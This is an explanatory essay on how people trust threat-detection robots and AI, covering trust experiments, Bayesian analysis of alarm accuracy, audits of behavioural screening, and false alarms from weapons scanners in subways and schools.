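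The NARS subscale on emotions comes closest to the expected pattern, with correlations of 0.07 for one robot and −0.24 for the other. Lin and colleagues report a test statistic of 0.93 for this difference, below the 1.96 needed for significance. The standard formula gives about 1.71, so they seem to have ignored the correlations' opposite signs. The corrected value still isn't significant, but it is close enough that a larger experiment might find the effect. With 59 people in each group, the experiment had only about a two-in-three chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 in a single group, and a lower chance of detecting a difference of that size between two groups.

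The robot may also have had too few humanlike traits to bother people who dislike humanlike machines. It had no face or voice, and it never offered sympathy. Lin and colleagues suggest that the NARS subscales on society and emotions might predict more if the robot expressed emotions. If they are right, what a robot expresses matters at least as much as what it detects in others, and a terse robot that reads faces might provoke little dislike.

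Anxiety doesn't explain the links between the questionnaires and trust either. Those links mostly stayed about the same when Lin and colleagues controlled for people's anxiety and sense of threat. Anxiety was a possible explanation because a frightened person might be slower to trust anything, and in the psychological group, people who feared the social influence of robots felt more anxious at every level of danger, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.35.

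RoTA scores did relate to how dangerous people thought the scenes were. In the psychological group's high-danger scenes, people with more confidence in psychological judgements gave higher threat ratings (0.34). The robot had called seven of those eight scenes threatening, so perhaps the people who trusted it followed its judgement. But again, the physics-based score related to threat ratings almost as strongly (0.29).

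### What the ratings leave out

Neither study measured relationship trust directly, because neither the convoy ratings nor the RoTA covered the robot's honesty and good will. Lin and colleagues told participants to consider "the general plausibility of the technology working as intended", which is close to asking for performance trust.

Matthews and colleagues acknowledge in their review that measures of trust in robots typically don't separate trust in a robot's performance from trust in it as a social partner. The RoTA doesn't separate them either, so its two factors could both be kinds of performance trust, one for tasks that people think machines are good at and the other for tasks that seem to need a human.

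The HIT is closer to measuring relationship trust, because it draws on Mayer and colleagues' model of ability, benevolence and integrity. Some of its items ask whether people would be comfortable if the robot took responsibility or acted without a human monitoring it. Scores on it correlated at 0.44 with trust in the psychological robot and at 0.07 with trust in the physics-based one. This hints that willingness to treat a robot as a partner matters more when the robot judges people. But someone might be happy to leave a robot unmonitored because it seldom makes mistakes. The regression also didn't confirm that the type of analysis moderated the effect.

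Lin and colleagues find further support for the teammate model in how people saw the robot during the task. In the psychological group, people who thought the robot was making more psychological judgements also trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.50, compared with only 0.09 in the other group. The researchers conclude that seeing the robot as humanlike increased trust when the task called for humanlike judgement.

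Believing the messages could have the same effect. A participant convinced by a message about facial temperature and stress would agree that the robot was making a psychological judgement and be confident in the verdict, while one who thought the message was nonsense might rate both low. In the physics-based group, a participant could find the X-ray message convincing and still see nothing psychological in it. The two groups would then differ even if nobody thought of the robot as a teammate.

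The participants also never learned whether the robot was right, since no bomb went off at the bus stop and nobody found a weapon there. The experiment therefore measured how willing people were to believe a robot with no track record. Attitudes measured by a questionnaire should matter most at this stage, and their influence may fade once the robot has a record, just as first expectations matter less over time in Guo and Yang's model. Lin and colleagues similarly warn that people who saw the robot as humanlike might trust it less if its judgements of people turned out to be wrong.

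Because the robot made no mistakes and showed no signs of bad faith, the experiment couldn't compare how each kind of trust is lost. A stronger test would let the robot fail in some conditions and mislead its partner in others, with physical and psychological evidence in each. Participants would also need to rate the robot's honesty separately from its accuracy.

In more recent work, people's judgements can at least be right or wrong. Matthews and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants first learned how strongly various cues indicated a threat. They then judged whether a human figure was dangerous, using cues they could see and others that a human or AI partner reported from sensors. People weighed the evidence fairly sensibly, but they gave some of the reported cues, including aggression, less weight than the visible ones. Aggression is a psychological cue, so this might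 reflect some distrust of machines that infer mental states. But the partner could also be human, and people may believe aggression more readily when they see it.

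## How accuracy, base rates and checking can justify different levels of trust

It is sensible to give little weight to a machine's reports of aggression if they are often wrong. An officer could trust a trace detector more than a machine that reads faces for this reason alone, without any opinion about either machine's intentions. How much more she should trust it depends on how accurate both machines are, how common threats are, and whether she can find out afterwards that an alarm was false.

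### What an alarm is worth

As an invented example, suppose a checkpoint has two detectors. The physical detector raises an alarm for 90% of real threats and 5% of harmless travellers. The behavioural detector, which looks for signs of hostile intent, raises an alarm for 70% of real threats and 20% of harmless travellers.

If 1% of travellers are dangerous, there are 100 dangerous people in every 10,000. The physical detector catches 90 of them but also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless people, so only 90 of its 585 alarms (15%) are real. The behavioural detector catches 70 and flags 1,980 harmless people, so only about 3% of its alarms are real.

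Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the answer for any base rate. If p is the base rate, h the share of real threats that set off an alarm and f the share of harmless people who do, the chance that an alarm is real is:

h·p / (h·p + f·(1 − p))

| Base rate of real threats | Chance that a physical alarm is real | Chance that a behavioural alarm is real |
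|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 3% |
| 10% | 67% | 28% |
| 40% | 92% | 70% |
| 80% | 99% | 93% |

The gap between the detectors is 12 percentage points when threats are rare and 39 points at a base rate of 10%, but it almost disappears at 80%. Most alarms from either detector are false when hardly anyone is dangerous and right when nearly everyone is, so the detector's quality matters most between these extremes. With these figures, the gap is widest at a base rate of about 11%.

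Dividing h by f gives the factor by which an alarm multiplies the odds of a threat. This factor is 18 for the physical detector and 3.5 for the behavioural detector. False alarms cause most of the difference. If the behavioural detector caught every threat but still flagged 20% of harmless people, its factor would rise to only 5. To match the physical detector while still missing 30% of threats, it would have to cut its false alarm rate to about 4%.

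The detectors also differ in how much an all-clear lowers the chance that a traveller is dangerous. The difference is small at a base rate of 10%, where the chance is about 1% after an all-clear from the physical detector and 4% after one from the behavioural detector. At a base rate of 80%, the chances are 30% and 60%. The officer should therefore treat the two detectors most differently when a verdict is surprising, such as an alarm where threats are rare or an all-clear where they are common.

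This affects how to read experiments that vary visible danger, because what participants see works like a base rate. In the convoy experiment, the robot's judgment mostly matched the scene. Even a participant who thought physical evidence was much more accurate than psychological evidence should have trusted both robots about equally when they labelled a riotous street threatening, because the riot already made a threat very likely. Similar average trust in the two robots is therefore weak evidence that people thought them equally accurate.

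People may likewise trust physical evidence more on a quiet street because of their beliefs about its accuracy, rather than because of a second kind of trust. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could ask participants how likely a threat seems before the verdict and how accurate they think each robot is. They could then test whether the type of analysis affects trust more than Bayes' rule predicts from those answers.

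The calculation is this simple only if the alarm gives the officer new information. If she can already see that a man is scowling, a camera alert that he looks angry adds little, because it is based on the same evidence. She can't see explosive residue, so an alarm from the trace detector usually tells her something new. A camera that detects a racing heart would also give her new information, but she would still have to decide what it means.

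In reality, far fewer than 1% of airport travellers are attackers. If one traveller in a million were dangerous, about one in 56,000 physical alarms and one in 286,000 behavioural alarms would be real. The officer would be right to doubt almost every alarm, but she could still be right to search the bag, because a search takes a few minutes and a bomb could kill everyone on board. Her willingness to act on an alarm can therefore reasonably be much higher than her confidence in it.

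### How well people and machines judge intentions

The invented figures probably make behavioural detection look better than it is. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has tried it, with human observers rather than machines, in a programme called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT). The programme expanded nationwide from 2007 and had about 3,000 officers at 176 airports by 2012. The officers watched passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception, usually for less than 30 seconds each, and gave points for each sign. They searched passengers who scored enough points and talked to them in a casual-sounding way, and they referred those who kept accumulating points to the police.

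The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Aviation Security* (2013) that the available evidence didn't support judging deception from behaviour. The report drew on four meta-analyses covering more than 400 studies, in which people making such judgements were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One meta-analysis found that people trained in fields such as law enforcement did no better than untrained people. Another found that people commonly expect liars to move their hands and feet more, but in experiments liars tend to move them less.

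If officers misjudge liars and truth-tellers at the same rate and are right 54% of the time, a judgement that someone is lying multiplies the odds of lying by only about 1.2. An officer who thought there was a 10% chance that a passenger was lying should raise it to 11.5% after judging that the passenger lied, which seems too small a change to justify the effort.

SPOT officers didn't apply the signs consistently either. Of 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 thought officers could interpret some of the behaviours differently from one another. Across 49 airports, individual officers referred from 0 to 26 passengers per 160 hours worked. Some of this variation may be reasonable because passengers and airports differ, but a machine whose alarm rate varied this much between units would need repair.

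The best evidence in SPOT's favour came from a 2011 study for the Department of Homeland Security. It found that SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on how the study defined one. Flaws in the comparison could account for much of this advantage. The officers knew which passengers they had chosen at random and may have searched them less carefully. Passengers chosen for their behaviour also started the search with more points, so they were more likely to be referred to the police and arrested. The department disputed GAO's criticisms.

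A small study of a similar programme abroad suggests another problem, which is that someone who seems to detect intentions may be responding to what people look like. Passengers selected for their behaviour were more likely to face further questioning than randomly chosen passengers, but no more likely than people with similar physical attributes. The researchers concluded that the extra referrals were mostly due to profiling.

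The TSA later shortened its list to 36 signs, such as how a person swallows and how wide open their eyes are, and collected 178 sources to support them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that only three of these sources provided valid evidence for the signs, and that 28 of the 36 signs had none. Most of the sources were news articles, opinion pieces and similar material. An officer has no good reason to rely on a sign that lacks valid evidence, though the sign could still be useful. The TSA nevertheless kept the method and had trained 2,541 screeners in a revised version by January 2019, according to the trade publication HSToday.

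Machines might do better than people because they can measure things that people miss. GAO found more promising results for automated technologies, though these were still at an early stage in 2013. One example is the analysis of microexpressions, which are involuntary and cross a face in a fraction of a second. People could link them to deception by analyzing video frame by frame, but this took hours. Software could in principle do it quickly and combine the results with data on movement and voice.

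Better measurement helps only if what is measured is a good sign of the emotion. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues' review of research on inferring emotions from faces, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But expressions vary considerably between cultures, situations and individuals, and the same expression can accompany different emotions or none, as when a man scowls because he is trying to read the departures board.

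A camera that recognised fear perfectly could still be a poor threat detector, because it would flag every passenger who was afraid of flying and might miss an attacker who felt calm. A company could therefore truthfully advertise high accuracy at recognising emotions even if most of the camera's alarms concerned harmless people. Physical evidence can also have an innocent explanation, as with the quarry worker's explosive residue, but many more travellers are nervous than work in quarries.

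The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives similar reasons for restricting emotion recognition. Its preamble expresses serious concerns about the technology's scientific basis. It lists the main shortcomings of these systems as limited reliability (they make many mistakes), a lack of specificity (the signs they use can have several causes) and limited generalisability (a system that works for one group or setting may fail in another). The preamble also cites the risk of discrimination and intrusion, particularly where an employer or a school has power over the people it monitors.

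The Act bans AI systems that infer emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and classes other emotion recognition as high-risk. It doesn't ban all emotion-recognition screening of airline passengers. Only some of its reasons, such as doubts about reliability, bear on whether an officer should believe a machine. Its worry about intrusion would remain, and probably get worse, even if a machine read emotions perfectly.

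### Physical detectors fail too

Weapons scanners show that physical detection can also disappoint. Evolv, an American company, makes walk-through scanners that use low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of hidden objects (Ferguson, 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). New York's police tested them at 20 subway stations for 30 days in the summer of 2024.

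ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reports 118 false positives in 2,749 scans, a rate of 4.29%. The scanners found 12 knives but no guns. CBS News gives the same figures. The police declined to say whether the knives were illegal or tools that riders may carry.

The false alarm rate is close to the hypothetical physical detector's 5%, but most of the alarms were false. Even if all 12 knives were illegal, they would make up only about 9% of the 130 results. The Legal Aid Society called the trial "objectively a failure", but the scanners may have found no guns because there were none to find. The figures also don't give a hit rate, since missed guns usually go unnoticed.

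The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made more serious allegations against Evolv in November 2024, alleging that the company had falsely claimed its scanners would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. According to the complaint, scanners in several schools missed weapons but flagged laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022, one reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. The school made the system more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%.

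The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), which set the terms of its settlement with Evolv, barred the company from misrepresenting what its scanners could do and let some schools cancel their contracts. The BBC notes that Evolv did not admit wrongdoing.

If a scanner flags half of all harmless people, its alarm can at most double the odds of a threat, even if it never misses a weapon. At a base rate of 10%, at most 18% of its alarms would be real, compared with 28% for the invented behavioural detector, so an officer would be right to trust the behavioural alarm more. Physics-based analysis deserves more trust only when the machine doing it is more accurate, and changing a setting can make the same machine much less trustworthy.

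CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* describes Evolv scanners in 27 Baltimore City high schools, which process 14,000 entries each morning. About 30% of entries, or roughly 4,200 a day, trigger an alert, nearly all because of items such as laptops and drink containers. The scanners had found no weapons in the previous school year and one BB gun in the current one. A school official suggested that the scanners act as a deterrent. She may be right, but an ineffective scanner in a school where nobody brings weapons would produce the same record.

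Gun detection cameras have a different weakness, which is that they can only detect visible guns. On 22 January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot another student dead, wounded a third and killed himself. The school's cameras used Omnilert's gun detection software, which did not detect his pistol. According to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026), the company confirmed that the gun had not been visible to the cameras running the software. Even software with a high detection rate in tests with visible guns would have missed it.

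In October 2025, the same company's software raised a false alarm at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, whose school system is separate from the city's. According to the Baltimore Banner, the software sent an alert at 7:04 pm about Taki Allen, a student holding a bag of crisps. Safety staff looked at the image and cancelled the alert within about two minutes. The principal nevertheless reported it at 7:17 to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Police arrived at 7:23 and drew their guns.

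The software's analysis was physics-based, but Maryland's Inspector General for Education concluded that Allen's hand movement, including its position and angle, had caused the alert, not the bag. Posture can therefore cause errors in a system designed to detect only objects, just as it can in one designed to detect aggression.

The superintendent of the county's schools defended the system in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, saying that it was supposed to send an alert so that people could look and decide whether there was cause for concern. This defence of the software is fair only if everyone treats an alert as a request to look at a picture. The principal told investigators that she hadn't noticed the cancellation until after she had contacted the police. WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips* describes a later lawsuit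 in which students claim that she overrode the cancellation. Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), in a joint statement with the county police, promised further steps after both had reviewed their responses.

Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that its software sends anything that might be a gun for human review because missing a real one is the worst possible outcome. The county's staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and according to The Baltimore Banner, fewer than 1% required them to contact the police. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reports the inspector general's finding as 99% false positives. The two claims differ slightly, because an alert about a toy gun might be reasonable and still not require the police. On either account, an alert justifies a quick look at the picture but is very weak evidence of a gun.

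### Finding out whether an alarm was false

New York's police could count 118 false positives because they could search a rider and find no weapon. If the scanners had instead flagged riders for hostile intent, the police could have questioned them, but an innocent person and a careful attacker would both deny any hostile intent. If a rider then went home peacefully, the alarm might have been false, or he might have changed his mind because the police had stopped him.

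A confession, a weapon or an attack can reveal a person's intentions, so true alarms are easier to confirm than false ones. An officer who searches a passenger and finds nothing can still suspect that the passenger was planning something. Someone who believes in a psychological detector may therefore count its successes without ever having to acknowledge its mistakes.

The TSA had this problem with SPOT. Over two years at 49 airports, the programme led to about 61,000 referrals, of which 8,700 went to the police and 365 ended in arrest. Officials told GAO that air marshals had passed 50 to 60 referrals to other agencies to look for links to terrorism, but those agencies rarely, if ever, told the TSA what they had found. Better communication would have solved part of the problem, but the TSA still wouldn't have known what the tens of thousands of other passengers had intended. And because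 it didn't know how many passengers were dangerous to begin with, it couldn't tell how many its officers had missed.

When nobody can check whether a person intended an attack, it is tempting to count other offences instead. The reasons for SPOT arrests included outstanding warrants, suspected drugs and undeclared currency. A 2008 report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, criticised treating the capture of smugglers or people with warrants as success in finding terrorists. Catching a man wanted for unpaid fines, who may well be nervous around the police, doesn't show that an officer can recognise a bomber.

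Checking also determines how much an officer can learn. At a base rate of 10%, about 13 of every 20 physical alarms would be real, compared with about 6 of every 20 behavioural ones. She would soon notice the difference if she could check them all. But if she can't check the behavioural alarms, she has no successes or failures to learn from, and in Guo and Yang's model her trust in that detector would stay at its starting level.

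Her uncertainty can itself justify lower trust, even if the behavioural detector is as good as its maker claims. Suppose she knows that it flags 20% of harmless people but has no way to know how many threats it catches. She thinks there is a 50% chance that it catches 70% of them and a 50% chance that it is worthless, flagging dangerous people no more often than harmless ones. If 10% of the people screened are dangerous, she should put the chance that an alarm is real at 20%, rather than the 28% that would be right if she knew the detector caught 70% of threats.

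This argument doesn't always favour low trust. If an officer thinks the detector might be either a bit worse or a bit better than claimed, the two possibilities could roughly cancel out. Poor checking also mainly preserves first impressions, good or bad, so an officer who starts out impressed by a psychological detector can stay impressed for years because nothing proves her wrong.

Tests don't entirely solve the problem, because an airport can put a fake bomb in a bag to check a trace detector or scanner, but it can't give a passenger a real intention to attack. It could hire actors to walk through the checkpoint pretending to plan an attack, but they might look more sinister or less frightened than a real attacker. A behavioural detector could then pass the test by detecting the acting rather than signs of a real intention.

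However, some physical alarms also can't be checked in time. Suppose a sensor in a crowded station reports a nerve agent. The officer can't safely go and look, and people could die while she waits for a laboratory to confirm it. She has to decide whether to evacuate based on how much she trusts the sensor. Laboratory tests may later show whether the alarm was real, which will help her judge the next one, but such alarms may be so rare that she never gets another.

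A psychological judgement can sometimes be easier to check. If software flags a traveller as lying when he says he is going to see his sister, the officer can ask for her number and ring her. If she has never heard of him, the officer will know within a minute that the software was right. If she confirms his story, she might be covering for him.

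## How the two kinds of trust act together when person and machine disagree

An officer can't settle most disagreements with a machine by making a phone call. Suppose a traveller looks harmless to her, but the machine reports a threat. She has a few seconds to decide whose judgement to follow, and she may consider both how good she thinks the machine is and what she thinks it is trying to do. If these two opinions always combined into a single level of trust, researchers could predict her decision by asking how much she trusts the machine.

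### Handing over control

Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* with a game about a simulated drone. They recruited 400 people online. Half of the players believed that a robot controlled the drone and half believed that another player did, but software made the choices in both cases.

In the main task, the drone searched for targets at one of two locations, which differed in weather and number of targets. Players chose the location they preferred and predicted which one the drone would choose. They then either let the drone decide or gave up some points to steer it themselves. A player who expected the drone to go to the wrong location had to decide whether overruling it was worth the points.

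The researchers varied two things independently:

- **Capability:** The more capable drone always succeeded in clear weather, and succeeded 83% of the time in rain and 66% in thunderstorms. The less capable one succeeded 66% of the time in clear weather and never in rain or storms.
- **Intention:** Some drones went after more targets even where they were likely to fail, while others preferred the safer location.

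Players saw the results of five searches, then decided whether to let the drone map terrain and fight fires, without seeing how well it did either task. Mapping required the same ability to work in bad weather as searching did, but the choice was between covering a wide area and making an accurate map. Firefighting required a new ability but involved a gamble similar to the one in the searches.

Players' ratings of the drone's capability changed by 0.14 (on a scale from 0 to 1) between searching and mapping, and by 0.17 between searching and firefighting. Their ratings of its willingness to take risks showed the opposite pattern, changing by 0.22 between searching and mapping and by 0.16 between searching and firefighting. These differences are small, but they suggest that people hold separate beliefs about a robot's abilities and its preferences, and apply each belief where it is relevant.

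Among the 200 players who thought they had a robot partner, beliefs about the drone's capability and intention both predicted overall trust, and capability mattered more than twice as much. But when players decided whether to hand over control, the effect of the drone's perceived intention depended on which option they preferred. According to the published model, going from the lowest to the highest rating of the drone's taste for risk would divide the odds of handing over control by about six for a player who preferred the safer option, and multiply them by about nine for a player who preferred the riskier one. These figures are rough, partly because the model also includes the mapping task, where players chose between coverage and accuracy.

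The same belief about a drone can therefore lead one person to hand over control and another to take it back, which a single trust score can't capture. A model that used only overall trust predicted the decisions clearly worse than one that also included capability, intention and the player's own preference. Part of that gap may come from leaving out the player's preference rather than the drone's intention. But removing intention from the full model worsened its fit about twice as much as removing capability did.

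"Intention" has a narrow meaning in this experiment. The drone had a risk preference but no motive to deceive or harm anyone, so the results concern shared priorities (which Prahl calls value congruence) more than good will. The drone dealt with weather and fires, so people can evidently care about a machine's priorities even when it doesn't analyse people.

Xie and colleagues didn't report whether capability and intention can make up for each other. In some cases they clearly can't, because a better camera may only help a rigged robot recognise the travellers it has been set to ignore.

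### Technical and personal disagreements

The players could overrule the drone but couldn't discuss a disagreement with it. In their 2026 review, Matthews and colleagues propose a theory of what happens when a person and a machine can have that discussion. They start from research on human teams, which distinguishes disputes about how to do a task from personal animosity. A dispute about the task can improve a team's work if the members handle it well, while animosity usually damages it. A task dispute can also turn into animosity, for instance when someone takes criticism of her plan personally.

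Under the theory, a disagreement is technical if the officer has the tool model. She and the machine may be using different methods or weighting the same evidence differently. She needs enough performance trust to think the machine's analysis is worth examining, and she can reach a compromise by looking at the evidence and the methods.

If she has the teammate model, the disagreement can become personal. She may think the machine has a low opinion of her work, has taken over a job that should be hers, or is trying to take charge. She still needs performance trust, but she also needs relationship trust, the belief that the machine is giving its reasons in good faith and trying to help the team.

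The theory also predicts how a person's attitude to the machine affects trust and conflict:

| Mental model | Attitude to the machine | Predicted trust | Predicted conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Positive | High performance trust | Little |
| Tool | Negative | Low performance trust | Technical disagreement |
| Teammate | Positive | High relationship trust | Little |
| Teammate | Negative | Low relationship trust | Personal disagreement |

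The predictions for positive attitudes are almost true by definition, since someone who likes a machine will tend to trust it and argue with it less. The predictions for negative attitudes are more informative. An officer who thinks a face-reading machine is a bad tool would be expected to complain about its false alarms, while one who thinks it is a bad teammate would be expected to complain that it undermines her.

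A lack of conflict isn't always good. Matthews and colleagues warn that people with an overly positive view of a machine may accept what it tells them without discussion, including its mistakes. An officer who always defers to her robot avoids conflict but adds little to the team's decisions. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, report overtrust in two experiments that simulated telling enemy combatants from civilians.

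Relationship trust might matter more during a disagreement than at other times because it affects how the officer takes the machine's explanation. If she thinks the machine has made an honest mistake, a fuller account of its readings may change her mind. If she thinks someone has set it to mislead her, she has reason to suspect that account too, and more explanation can't restore her trust until she has independent evidence, such as an inspection of the machine's settings.

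Research on people gives this idea some support. The review cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which participants could either cooperate or look after themselves. Trust predicted cooperation more strongly when self-interest conflicted more with the group's interests. The meta-analysis emphasised benevolence as an explanation, because people in such a conflict need to believe that the other side won't simply serve itself. Nobody has yet tested whether the same is true of people and machines.

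The theory as a whole is also largely untested. Matthews and colleagues call it preliminary and acknowledge little evidence on how mental models affect reasoning and conflict. They propose testing whether the tool model, quantitative reasoning and technical disputes tend to occur together, and whether the teammate model, reasoning by story and personal disputes do too. A convincing test would also have to measure performance trust and relationship trust separately.

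### Weighing the same cues

The technical side of the theory draws on an established method, the Brunswik Lens Model, which describes how people judge something they can't observe directly from cues that they can. Each cue has a validity, which is how strongly it is associated with the thing being judged, and a utilisation, which is how much weight the person gives it. One study used the model to examine how people used cues such as range, speed and radar signature to judge whether aircraft on a radar screen were hostile.

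Comparing validities with utilisations shows where a person's judgement goes wrong. The officer might give too much weight to a scowl and too little to an abandoned bag. Researchers can also compare the weights of several judges to find out why they disagree.

Suppose an officer and a robot both use two cues, angry gestures and arousal (signs such as a racing heart, which the robot's sensors detect). Each cue counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and each partner multiplies the cues by their weights and adds the results. With invented weights, they would score three travellers as follows:

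| | Officer | Robot | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of angry gestures | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Weight of sensed arousal | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| **Score for a calm-looking but aroused traveller** | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| **Score for an angry-looking traveller who isn't aroused** | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| **Score for a traveller with both signs** | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The officer and the robot disagree about the calm-looking traveller because the robot gives arousal more than twice as much weight as the officer does. They agree completely about the traveller with both signs, though for different reasons. If most suspicious travellers showed both signs, the two could work together for weeks without a dispute and then disagree about a man who stood quietly with a racing heart. The officer might think the robot had developed a fault, even though it was using the same weights as before.

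Averaging the weights gives the calm-looking traveller a score of 0.35. This compromise is fair because both partners move equally far, but it isn't necessarily accurate. If the robot's weights match the cues' real validities, the average makes the team less accurate than the robot alone. But if racing hearts are common among harmless travellers, the officer may be right to give arousal little weight.

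A compromise between scores can also leave one partner with no effect on the decision. If the rule is to search anyone who scores above 0.4, the robot's score would lead to a search but the compromise score wouldn't. The person isn't searched, as the officer wanted, even though the compromise score lies between hers and the robot's.

A better approach is to show her both sets of weights, which researchers call cognitive feedback. She and the robot's makers can then argue about how much weight a racing heart should get, and ideally use past cases to find out. Matthews and colleagues expect this feedback to build performance trust if it shows that the machine uses a rational process. But the approach depends on past cases with known answers, which are scarce when the question is what a traveller intended.

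In this example, both the gestures and the arousal are signs of a state of mind, so the robot is making a psychological judgement, but the dispute is still technical.

This part of the theory gets some support from the experiment in which people were fairly sensible in how they weighed visible cues and a partner's reports. But the experiment shows how people use a partner's reports, not how they settle disagreements with the partner. An officer who gives a robot's report sensible weight may still resent having to defend her decision to the robot.

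### Competing stories about a person

People often explain behaviour with a story rather than a score. Suppose the officer thinks the man with the racing heart has just quarrelled with his wife, while the robot's explanation is that he is working up the courage to attack someone. These two accounts can't be averaged. Saying that the man is upset about his marriage and also planning a small attack would create a third story, which neither partner proposed and no evidence supports.

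The officer and the robot could average their probabilities. If the officer thought there was a 10% chance that a man was planning an attack and the robot estimated 60%, the average would be 35%. This can help in deciding how many staff to send, but it doesn't explain why his heart is racing. The possible explanations also call for different responses. The officer might ask whether he is all right if he has had a quarrel, but she should keep her distance and get help if he is about to attack someone.

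Looking for evidence that fits one story better than the other would be more useful. If a woman is standing a few metres away with her arms folded and the man's passport in her hand, the officer's story looks better. If he is travelling alone and keeps moving towards the most crowded part of the hall, the robot's story looks better. US intelligence analysts use formal versions of this, such as asking a devil's advocate to attack the preferred story or having two teams argue for rival ones.

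Matthews and colleagues accept that such a dispute can stay impersonal, as when an analyst treats an AI's account as one more document to check. But stories about people involve motives, and disagreement over them can easily lead to suspicion about the motives of whoever disagrees. Matthews and colleagues imagine an AI that works for intelligence analysts in a country hostile to the United States. If it concludes that American intentions are benign in some situation, the analysts may regard it as disloyal. A checkpoint officer could see a robot the same way if it defends a man the officer has already accused.

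### A robot that argued its case

The evidence for personal conflict comes mainly from a simulation. Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2024), in *Compromise in Human-Robot Collaboration for Threat Assessment*, asked 87 participants to judge how threatening urban scenes were, with help from a robot partner. The researchers designed the scenes so that the robot would usually disagree with the participant. Participants then made a final assessment, either moving towards the robot's view or keeping their own.

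In some conditions, participants could have a scripted dialogue with the robot, in which it justified its assessment. In one condition they also heard its inner speech, as the robot talked to itself aloud while working towards a verdict. In the control conditions, the robot either gave a single transparency message or stated that its intentions were good. The researchers also varied whether the robot compromised after a dialogue.

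Participants were generally willing to compromise, especially when the robot reported a threat in a scene that looked safe. This is reasonable, because a sensor might detect a weapon that nobody can see, and an unnecessary alert usually does less harm than a missed attack. When a robot reports that a dangerous-looking street is safe, people have to discount what they can see in order to trust it, and they could be killed if it is wrong.

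The researchers expected dialogue and inner speech to increase trust and compromise, but trust and compromise were both lower than in the control conditions. Cumings's doctoral dissertation, *Expanding on the Impact of Humanness on One's Willingness to Trust Automated Partners* (2026), seems to describe the same experiment and also reports that inner speech reduced trust. The result was statistically significant at the 5% level, which makes chance a less likely explanation but doesn't show that the effect was large. If each participant met only one version of the robot, each version had only about 20 participants.

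In their 2026 review, Matthews and colleagues suggest that the robot's talking may have increased performance trust a little by making its reasoning clearer, but also made it seem more like a teammate. Because it kept disagreeing, it seemed an obstructive teammate, and the loss of relationship trust outweighed any gain. In the control conditions, people could see the robot as an advanced tool and accept that tools make mistakes in confusing places.

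Other research gives some support to this explanation. George Mason University, in a news article about a study of how people respond to robots that break their trust, suggests that humanlike behaviour strengthens rapport but also raises expectations, so people may react to a failure as if it had broken a social relationship. The review also cites an air traffic control simulation in which people were more likely to accept advice from artificial agents that were humanlike but low in rank. If people accept a humanlike manner in a subordinate, the problem with the arguing robot may have been that it didn't behave like one.

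But performance trust alone could also explain the result. Participants who hear only a verdict and one reason have to imagine the rest of the robot's analysis, and they may imagine it as better than it is. If the robot answers questions, they learn more of its reasoning, and should trust its judgement less if that reasoning is weak. Inner speech might be especially revealing, because a robot that works through a problem aloud can sound unsure even if its conclusion is right.

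The dialogue may also have been bad. A scripted robot can answer only the questions its writers anticipated, so a participant who pointed out that the crowd was waiting for a bus might have got more information about sensor readings. This annoys people in customer service software even when they don't think the software is hostile. Better dialogue might solve the problem without changing the robot's apparent intentions.

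The control conditions, transparency messages and statements of good intent, are both meant to increase trust. If they did, trust could have been lower with dialogue even if dialogue did no harm. Testing whether dialogue was worse than saying nothing would require a robot that gave only its verdict.

Less compromise may not have been a bad outcome. If the robot's assessment was wrong, people were right to keep their own view. A dialogue that exposes a poor argument and leads people to reject it is useful, regardless of its effect on trust ratings.

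Separate ratings of the robot's competence and its good faith would help decide between these explanations. If Matthews and colleagues are right, dialogue should mainly have lowered ratings of good faith, and people who saw the robot as more humanlike should have reacted worse. If the arguments were weak, ratings of competence should have fallen most. Kox and Kerstholt (2025) collected such ratings by repeatedly asking people about a robot's ability, benevolence and integrity. Their study covered the robot's assessment errors and its choices between courses of action, such as taking the faster or the safer route.

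### When inner speech helped

Other experiments suggest that inner speech isn't always a mistake. Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues gave people questionnaires before and after they worked with a robot, and found that inner speech affected how alive and intelligent the robot seemed. This fits the view that hearing a robot's thoughts encourages people to form a humanlike mental model of it, but a robot can seem alive and intelligent without seeming trustworthy.

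*What robots want?* (Pipitone and Chella, 2021) found that inner speech affected how well a robot functioned and how transparent it was in a cooperative task. Talking to itself let the robot do further reasoning and planning, so part of the benefit may have come from the robot working better rather than from people liking it more. In *The robot and the nurse prepare for surgery* (Pipitone, Cataldo and colleagues, 2025), a virtual robot helped operating room nurses practise laying out surgical instruments. Its inner speech explained its reasoning and reminded the nurses of the rules, and the researchers saw potential for trustworthy training.

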